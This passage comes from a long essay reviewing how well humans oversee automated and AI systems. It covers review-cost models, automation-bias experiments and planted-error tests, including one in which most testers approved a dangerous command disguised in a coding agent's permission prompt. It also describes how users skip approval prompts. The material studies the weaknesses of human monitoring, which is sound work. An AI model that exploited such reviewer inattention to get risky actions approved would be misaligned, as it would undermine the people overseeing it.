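Here p0 is the chance of an error before any review, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the review lasts, and κ measures the reviewer's skill at finding errors. If p0 is 20%, p∞ is 2% and κ is 2, half an hour of review lowers the chance of an undetected error to 8.6%, an hour to 4.4% and two hours to 2.3%. The first half hour therefore lowers it by 11.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the entire second hour.

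Errors that escape review come back later as complaints or corrections, which the same team must handle. With AI, the average task gets quicker, but a few take very long and delay everything behind them in the queue. In the paper's illustration, a task takes 1 hour on average by hand and 0.85 hours with AI, including the corrections, but the AI-assisted times vary much more. If tasks arrive at half the rate the team could handle by hand, the average wait is 33 minutes with manual work and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait only when manual work would keep the team busy more than about 76% of the time.

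The reviewer in the model can also decide which drafts to check. A quick look at a draft suggests a probability π that it contains an error. An hour of review costs θ because of the delay to other tasks, and a missed error costs K. Leaving aside the errors that nobody could find, the reviewer chooses *r* to minimise

θr + Kπe^(−κr).

The first term is the cost of the review and the second is the expected cost of missing an error. More review is worthwhile as long as the loss it prevents, κKπe^(−κr) per hour, is greater than θ. Setting *r* to zero shows when it is worth starting at all, which is when π is above the threshold

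π* = θ/(κK).

The break-even formula also applies here, with the cost of delay replacing the $5. As the queue grows, θ rises, which raises the threshold. Reviewers then pass more drafts unread and spend less time on those they read.

Reviewing also lengthens the queue, which makes further reviewing harder to justify, so Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the level of θ at which the amount of reviewing and the length of the queue are consistent. In one example, tasks keep arriving at the same rate but more of them are risky and need more attention, so the queue grows and the threshold for review rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%. A draft with a 30% chance of an error would get about half an hour of review before the change and none after it.

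In the model, a busier team does not necessarily have a higher threshold, because the amount of review and the cost of delay affect each other. The model is illustrated with chosen numbers, not workplace data. But it shows that checking can decline even without a conflict of interest, since the reviewer takes into account the full cost of delays and missed errors. If customers or another department bear the cost of errors instead, the team has even less reason to check, and its own figures make the AI look cheaper than it is.

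Passing some drafts unread doesn't make oversight nominal. A reviewer who studies the risky drafts and approves the rest unread may catch more errors than one who skims them all. But that reviewer has to spot the risky drafts at a glance, which is hard when an AI system writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

### Formal and real authority

A reviewer who judges a draft by its appearance depends on the machine for information about the machine's own work. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies managers who depend on their subordinates in this way. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions.

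In one model, a superior must choose one of several projects or none, and at least one project would be very bad. The superior and the subordinate can each make an effort to find out what the projects are worth. A superior who finds out picks the project that is best for her. One who doesn't will approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because the proposal is probably good for her too and a blind choice could be disastrous. She can overrule the subordinate at any time but has no basis for doing so, which leaves the subordinate with real authority.

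A superior has less reason to investigate when her subordinate is better informed and more trustworthy. Suppose the best project is worth B to the superior, the subordinate is informed with probability *e*, and the subordinate's favourite project is worth, on average, a share α of B to the superior. If the superior approves proposals without looking, she gets αeB on average, so finding the best project herself adds (1 − αe)B. That is 58% of B if *e* is 70% and α is 60%, but only 14.5% if *e* is 95% and α is 90%.

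The same reasoning applies if a machine takes the subordinate's place. In the SCHUFA case, the lenders had formal authority over each loan, but much of the real authority lay with the agency that had calculated the score. Aghion and Tirole find that superiors also investigate less when they have too many subordinates or too little time. Sharing responsibility can also reduce investigation, because each person gets only part of the benefit and may leave the work to the others. Rules that require two people to verify a result carry this risk unless each person has to verify it separately.

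The comparison has limits. Approving an unread proposal makes sense only if it is better on average than doing nothing. When an official has to confirm a fraud accusation, it may be much safer to refuse until someone produces evidence. The model allows for this, because a superior who would be harmed by some projects can withhold approval until the subordinate rules them out. Rubber-stamping also has a benefit in a company, where subordinates work harder on proposals when they don't expect a veto, but this benefit doesn't apply to a program that calculates credit scores.

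### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who decides to investigate also has to know how. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined this problem in chemical plants and other process industries, where operators had once run the equipment themselves. Designers automated what they could and left the operators to monitor the computer for faults and take over when something went wrong.

Operators who rarely control a plant lose the fine timing of their actions and are slower to recall what they know, since memory depends on use. They also lack a sense of what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. People take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of monitors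 was relying on what it had learned from manual work, experience that later generations would not have.

People monitoring an automated system become less attentive over time, an effect called vigilance decrement. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge put the limit of effective watching at about half an hour, even for motivated people, and later tests have measured the decline. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator can't check in real time that a computer is following its rules if it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task" if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision in the first place.

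*The Institutional Window* (2026) models the loss of skill. To keep their skill constant, people must work on at least a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases themselves, where π is now the machine's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures and γ is how fast their skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, the share is 50% when the machine fails in 10% of cases and 91% when it fails in 1%. For radiology, the paper estimates the share at more than nine cases in ten, which would use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. The result depends on the assumption that people learn mainly from the machine's failures. Radiologists who practise on old scans with known answers could probably keep their skills with fewer cases.

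Loss of skill makes the other problems worse. In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, halving the reviewer's skill κ doubles the threshold for checking. The reviewer then reads fewer drafts, gets less practice and may lose more skill. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a similar problem across generations: if AI does the work that junior staff used to learn from, fewer of them become experts who can check its output.

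### Calculation or habit

These models show how checking could decline, but not how often it does, and most of the numbers above are illustrations. To find out whether an office is below its break-even point, someone would have to measure the machine's error rate, the reviewers' catch rate, and the costs of checks and missed errors.

The models also can't show whether reviewers calculate at all. A reviewer who has worked out whether checking is worthwhile and one who clicks "approve" out of habit will both check less as the machine improves, and their records may look identical. Their behavior should differ when conditions change. If a software update triples the error rate and the employer announces it, a calculating reviewer should start checking again the same day, while one acting from habit may carry on as before. Raising the penalty for missed errors should likewise affect the calculating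 reviewer much more. Many reviewers may combine the two, having stopped checking for a good reason and never reconsidered.

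## Laboratory experiments on people checking machine advice

In the 1990s, psychologists used flight simulators to measure how often people catch a machine's errors, and later experiments have used mammograms, heart sounds, school records and funding applications. Participants often follow bad advice, even when they have years of training. They also overrule good advice, and models of declining effort don't explain this.

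### Missed faults and false prompts

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail, but told them the gauges and map were always accurate.

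The session contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction at six others, which tested both forms of automation bias, omission errors (missing an unannounced event) and commission errors (following a wrong instruction). Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen.

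| Average number of correct responses | Aid right (88 events) | Aid silent (6 events) | Aid wrong (6 events) | All 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always obeys the aid | 88 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Students with the aid | 83.0 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 88.7 |
| Students without the aid | 71.9 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall than those without it, because it helped them with many events that the others missed. However, they scored barely higher than they would have by always following it. They caught nearly half of its 12 errors, but lost almost all of that gain by responding wrongly to five events that it had announced correctly.

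The students thought the aid was fallible. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Those who made the most errors tended to feel they could leave the gauges and map to the aid. In a follow-up experiment, adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error, which suggests that rules that rely on two people to verify a result may not prevent such errors.

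Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then answered in a questionnaire that the warning alone wouldn't justify doing so. In another simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. A reviewer who sincerely reports having checked something may therefore be wrong.

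### Wrong suggestions in medical images

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had made up the system and deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

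The experiment did not test the radiologists without suggestions. Correct suggestions may have helped them reach 80%, so the fall to 20% probably overstates how much worse they did than they would have done alone. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers rated the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. With only three readers at each level, the exact figures could easily change in a larger study.

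Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a 2026 study of skin disease in which knowledge also protected people. Non-experts judging whether a mole was cancerous tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong. Primary care doctors usually recognised its mistakes, although they had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, suggests that doctors check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use it to form an opinion. Dratsch's experiment suggests that this protection has limits, perhaps because two careful radiologists can disagree about the right category on a rating scale.

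### An AI system that gets worse

A reviewer also has to notice when a system that used to work begins to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians and medical students, including 18 final-year students. Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had achieved 96% accuracy in earlier tests, but had edited its advice to be right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

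Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Half of them had to give an answer before seeing the advice and could then change it. Their first answers did not become significantly less accurate from block to block, so harder recordings or tiredness can't easily explain the fall.

In the first block, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI alone but worse than people alone. Participants would have done best by trusting the AI at first and then switching it off, but few realised that anything had changed. Only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes.

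Participants went against the AI's advice 58% of the time in the last block, so they were not rubber-stamping it. The advice in that block was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, which meant that going against it always gave the correct one. Participants had a higher catch rate than the students in the flight simulator, but guessing at random would have produced a rate of 50%.

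One form of cognitive forcing is to ask people to record their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that they compare the two instead of letting the machine's answer shape their own. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help but found no sign that it did. Over the whole experiment, people who answered first performed about as well as those who saw the advice first. In the last block, they got 52% right, compared with 65% for the advice-first group, but 24 people in each group is too few to conclude that cognitive forcing does harm.

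The researchers suspect that participants doubted themselves more than they doubted the AI. Those who answered first became less confident in their first answers, although these were no less accurate. Someone who believes a system is 96% accurate has good reason to give way when they disagree with it. Lijo's AI reviewer made a similar mistake when it received a false error rate. In both experiments, the reviewer had wrong information about the machine, and examining a single case carefully would not have corrected it.

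Other experiments give more support to having people answer before they see the machine's advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had participants judge defendants accused of various crimes. Incorrect AI advice harmed participants' judgements more when they saw it before making their own. People in the skin disease study also deferred more when they saw an explanation first. Answering first may work only when people are confident enough in their initial answer to defend it.

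### Many overrides, no improvement

People can also change a machine's answers often without improving them. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each teenager, such as favourite subject and family socio-economic status. Participants could get an estimate from either a statistical model or another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

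Participants who couldn't adjust the model's estimate chose to use the model 66% of the time. Letting participants adjust the estimate raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their answers. But their answers were slightly less accurate, missing the true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for those who couldn't adjust it.

Participants who could change the estimate did so in 63% of cases, even though it was already filled in. They were less likely to change the worst estimates, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, than the better ones. When they did change the worst estimates, they changed them by less.

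An estimate was badly wrong when a teenager had done much better or worse than the profile suggested, and participants had only the profile to judge by. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power over the result but lacked epistemic access. A teacher who knew the teenager might have done better. Someone who saw only the 63% override rate would probably have thought these participants were diligent reviewers.

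Reviewers may also correct a machine's errors about some people but not others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands using predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, showing no sign of automation bias. In the second experiment, however, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm made no significant difference.

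Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence in their third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after a Dutch scandal in which the authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but hard to test, because no comparable group of officials had missed the news. If selective adherence does occur in an office, an auditor would have to compare the overrides for different groups to detect it, because the overall override rate is not enough.

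### Explanations that increase deference

Explaining a machine's answer is an obvious remedy when reviewers know too little about it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this outside the laboratory in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 real entries to a global health competition. Some entries came without AI advice, some with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some with both the recommendation and a written rationale.

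In an experiment covering 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than those without it. When the AI gave a rationale, evaluators agreed with it even more often on subjective criteria. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), put this increase at 12 percentage points and found no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts were as susceptible to the AI's influence as other evaluators.

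The extra agreement did not lead to better decisions than the bare recommendation did. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the latest version of the research, bare recommendations improved decisions but explained ones did not. Evaluators who read a rationale were particularly likely to reject entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance. In the earlier conference paper, evaluators with either kind of AI advice did better than unaided ones, so the claim that explanations cancel out the benefit is less secure. The expert panel is also an imperfect standard, since it may have misjudged some entries.

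GPT-4 generates both its recommendation and its rationale by producing plausible text. The rationale may not describe how the model reached its answer, and it can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong. An evaluator who reads it may feel they have examined the entry. The team's mouse-tracking data partly fit this account, since evaluators who clicked more when the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it. But they may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

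Explanations can also make people less likely to follow machine advice if they reveal something objectionable. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants made lending decisions with an AI system's predictions of default risk. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, which gave them a financial reason not to learn about the discrimination, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations.

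### Rejecting good advice

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the alternative. They suggested that people forgive other people's errors more readily than an algorithm's. A reviewer with this attitude might catch some of a machine's errors but would also reverse many correct decisions.

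In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found instead that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. This may be compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding, because their participants were averse to the algorithm only after seeing it perform. Those who hadn't seen it perform were indifferent or preferred it. Sele and Chugunova's participants, who also received no feedback, mostly preferred the algorithm. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), earlier studies linked complex tasks and time pressure to over-reliance, and found less of it when people had to answer to others for their decisions.

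Experts can also give a machine's advice too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which people discounted correct AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians diagnosing difficult cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Rubber-stamping GPT-4's answers would have raised the physicians' scores on those cases, but nobody would have caught the model's remaining errors.

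### How people and AI perform together

Because people err in both directions, a few experiments can't show whether adding a person to a machine usually helps. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

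The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks had significantly better results. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI outperformed people. This is probably because someone who knows the task better than the machine can tell which advice to reject, while someone who knows it less well rejects good advice along with bad.

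A larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found much the same. Across 1,955 results, people with AI beat people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Results differed widely between experiments.

Average accuracy is also a narrow measure of oversight because it weights all errors equally. A reviewer who introduces ten trivial errors but prevents one fatal mistake appears to do harm. In many of the experiments, people made their own decisions with machine advice, which is a different task from checking decisions a machine has already made.

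Some of the poor results may come from how researchers design the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 studies behind the 2024 figures, found that most gave participants no feedback on whether their decisions were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was likely to err. Studies with feedback had somewhat better results. Among studies that also gave participants explanations, people working with AI did better than either the person or the AI alone when there was feedback, but worse than the better of the two when there was none. These comparisons are between different studies, so something other than feedback could explain the differences. Still, the experiments without feedback resemble many workplaces. Caseworkers, for example, seldom hear what happened after they closed a file.

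### From the laboratory to the workplace

In several of these experiments, researchers chose the machine's errors. Dratsch and colleagues invented their AI system, and Schlicker and colleagues edited the advice theirs gave. A real system's errors may be easier or harder for a person to spot. In the skin disease study, the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but people did much better when an image showed atypical symptoms or unrelated features. If a real system errs mostly on images of the second kind, doctors may catch more of its errors than if a researcher had placed them at random.

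The machines in the experiments were also wrong unusually often. The flight aid failed at 12% of events, the suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were wrong for 30% of mammograms, and Schlicker's system was wrong for half of the recordings. At work, a reviewer may see hundreds of correct outputs before a wrong one, which could make people less careful than they were in the laboratory. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI system read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

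The sessions were short. Skitka's lasted a little over an hour, and Schlicker's covered 40 recordings. They were too short to show whether reviewers would, over months, learn a system's weaknesses or lose the skill to notice them. Participants also had less information than they would have on the job. A doctor who is unsure about a heart sound can examine the patient, although doctors in a busy clinic may not have time.

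No one died or lost a job when participants in these experiments made mistakes. Students took part in Skitka's experiments for course credit, and Sele and Chugunova paid an average bonus of about six Swiss francs for accuracy. When Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots more accountable, performance didn't change significantly, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with. Money can also discourage people from looking closely, as it did with Chan's lenders, so higher stakes at work would not necessarily make reviewers more careful.

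## Planted errors in software approvals and baggage screening

Planting errors in ordinary work can show how often reviewers catch them, which an approval rate can't. If a researcher slips 100 dangerous requests in among the real ones and the reviewers reject 14, they probably catch about 14% of similar requests, regardless of how many others they reject.

The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones without being recognisable as tests. The researcher also has to count false alarms.

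### One dangerous command per tester

Coding agents are AI programs that write software and run commands on the user's computer. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with the agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

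Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Unless Anthropic chose the timing at random, the late group may have included more people who click quickly and so get through more prompts.

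Anthropic published the result to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had a reason to welcome a low human score. Its announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of harmless ones that testers blocked. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so some may have seen the danger and approved anyway because they thought the environment was disposable. By the break-even formula, checking isn't worth the effort if an error does no harm. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The experiment is strong evidence about these testers but weaker evidence about developers at work. Still, even if developers caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would miss almost half.

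In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent, which in some tasks produced code with a hidden defect planted by the researchers. The code passed the automatic checks supplied with the task, but the researchers had warned participants that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

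Participants readily noticed defects that made the checks fail, but this didn't keep them alert for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

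### Which requests people read

Anthropic also reports that its customers approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used that setting or told the program to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still see. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

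Users reject plans more often than permission prompts, which suggests that people read a request when it concerns something they have an opinion about. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted the agent to build, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of one technical step, with dozens more to follow. But rejection rates, like other override rates, can differ for reasons other than how closely people read. Users may reject more plans because more plans are wrong, or because rejecting one is a convenient way to request changes. Most commands are probably harmless, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them. The results with planted commands support the view that people don't read permission prompts closely, but Anthropic did not run an equivalent test with plans.

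A survey of 203 developers points in the same direction. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, not a significant difference. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users hear more such stories, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for agent use. The developers reported their own habits, and they may not notice how often they approve without reading.

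Some approval prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 incident reports, attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not the code that determines its effect. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. The two problems are connected, since people have little reason to keep answering prompts they can't judge.

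Reading the plan doesn't make up for skipping the prompts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. But an agent can depart from a sensible plan at any step, and someone who stopped reading after approving the plan would not notice.

### How experienced users supervise agents

Approving each action is only one way to supervise an agent, and Anthropic's usage data from February 2026 show that people change their method as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for the most experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who have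 had about 10 sessions, according to figures reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. That could be an improvement if users step in at the right moments. Part of the change may reflect the default setting, which required new users to approve each action until they learned to turn the prompts off. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it early, so the experienced users may differ from the beginners in more than experience.

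Interruption rates also don't measure what share of an agent's errors users catch, because users can interrupt to add an instruction or change their minds, and they have more time to do so when an agent works longer without asking. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interruptions may therefore keep the work on course without replacing the security check that the prompts were supposed to provide.

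### Test images in passengers' bags

Airports have planted errors in real work for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US introduction of threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, staff treat the threat as real. When a screener overlooks an artificial threat, the system records a miss.

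Baggage screeners look for threats themselves and don't usually check a machine's verdict, so their results provide little evidence about automation bias. The results are better evidence of how well people find a rare problem among many harmless items.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyses four years of records from a European airport. The screening system projected images of threats onto the X-rays of 2.9% of bags, which produced about 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners. The paper compares these with 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items past the X-ray position. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests. Overall, screeners found the item in 79% of covert tests, a lower rate than for the projected images. Some projected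 images look artificial, and screeners may come to recognise those they have seen before.

Scoring one person fairly takes many tests. At first, the airport needed about 93 projected images per screener for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people. By the end, when most screeners scored highly and were harder to tell apart, it needed 189 images. A benefits office that planted one error a week in each caseworker's files would take almost two years to reach 93, though it could measure the whole team's catch rate much sooner.

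### Covert tests at American checkpoints

American covert tests have produced much worse results, although the government keeps the exact figures secret. According to Good Morning America, ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover teams had got weapons or explosive materials through screening 95% of the time. For a later round in 2017, Fortune (2017) cites an ABC source who put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%. The unclassified summary by the homeland security department's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2017) gives no rate but identifies weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures. The leaked percentages therefore describe whole checkpoints, including any items that screeners missed because the equipment never showed them.

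According to the inspector general's 2019 testimony, the 2017 round covered 20 airports of different sizes and categories. The European study covered one airport and counted only tests at the X-ray position. In its data, the odds of finding an item were almost 90% lower in the most complex tests than in the simplest. A catch rate depends on which errors are planted, so a tester can raise or lower it by choosing easier or harder ones.

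Covert tests also fail if staff know about them. According to Defense Daily, officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) compromised tests of airport access controls in 2006 by sending out details of the method and a description of a tester. A high score after such a warning would show only that staff can spot a test they expect. Even a valid result improves nothing unless somebody acts on it. In 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that a classified audit using covert tests had raised serious concerns about screening procedures, and that the TSA had not responded five months later.

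### The low-prevalence effect

Real threats are rare, which makes them harder to catch. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search simulated baggage for targets. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It differs from vigilance decrement, in which people miss more targets the longer they watch.

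Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer "nothing there", but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't change significantly. Signal detection theory separates these two things. If *d′* is the ability to tell a threat from a harmless object and *c* is the amount of evidence a person demands before reporting one, then

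share of threats found = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of harmless bags stopped = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a screener with a *d′* of 2 who sees 10,000 bags, 10 of them with a threat.

| Evidence demanded | Threats found | Threats missed | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (c = 0) | 8.4 | 1.6 | 1,585 |
| Strict (c = 1) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 227 |

The strict screener can tell threats from harmless bags as well as the neutral one but misses three times as many threats. Strictness spares 1,358 passengers a needless search and lets through 3.4 more threats, so it is the better policy unless missing a threat is more than about 400 times as bad as searching a harmless bag. Missing a bomb obviously is, but a screener with a queue of impatient passengers deals with the burden of searches every day and may never experience the consequences of a miss.

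Both professionals and novices miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with dramatic results were more likely to be published, so the true effect may be smaller than the published average. There are also exceptions, such as *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Rewards can help people find rare targets, which matters for experiments where participants have nothing at stake. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets, but a target's frequency affected their performance more than its reward did.

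The low-prevalence effect may partly explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an online game in which players approved or blocked a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught about two thirds of them. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, in some cases after more than 50 ordinary prompts, and caught it 13.6% of the time. The players also knew that they were looking for threats and lost points for mistakes, so rarity can't explain the whole difference. Catching every threat didn't always reflect good judgement, since about 35% of players did it but only 21% did it while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

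Planting errors makes errors more common, so it can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and pointed out that T afterwards. In a second experiment with two targets, the benefit depended on how often each target appeared in the extra displays. If a benefits office planted only wrong dates, its caseworkers might get better at finding wrong dates but not wrong amounts. Its measured catch rate would then be higher than the rate for the errors its software actually makes.

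## Override records from welfare offices, police and courts

An agency's software logs what it proposed and what the official decided while everyone works as usual, so using these records doesn't disturb the work being measured, as planting errors does. But the records usually show how often officials overrode the software but not what share of its errors they caught.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

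From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The program answered eight of its 24 questions from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. It then calculated a score and proposed a profile. About a third of people were assigned the third profile, which shut them out of most training and job schemes, and they could not appeal.

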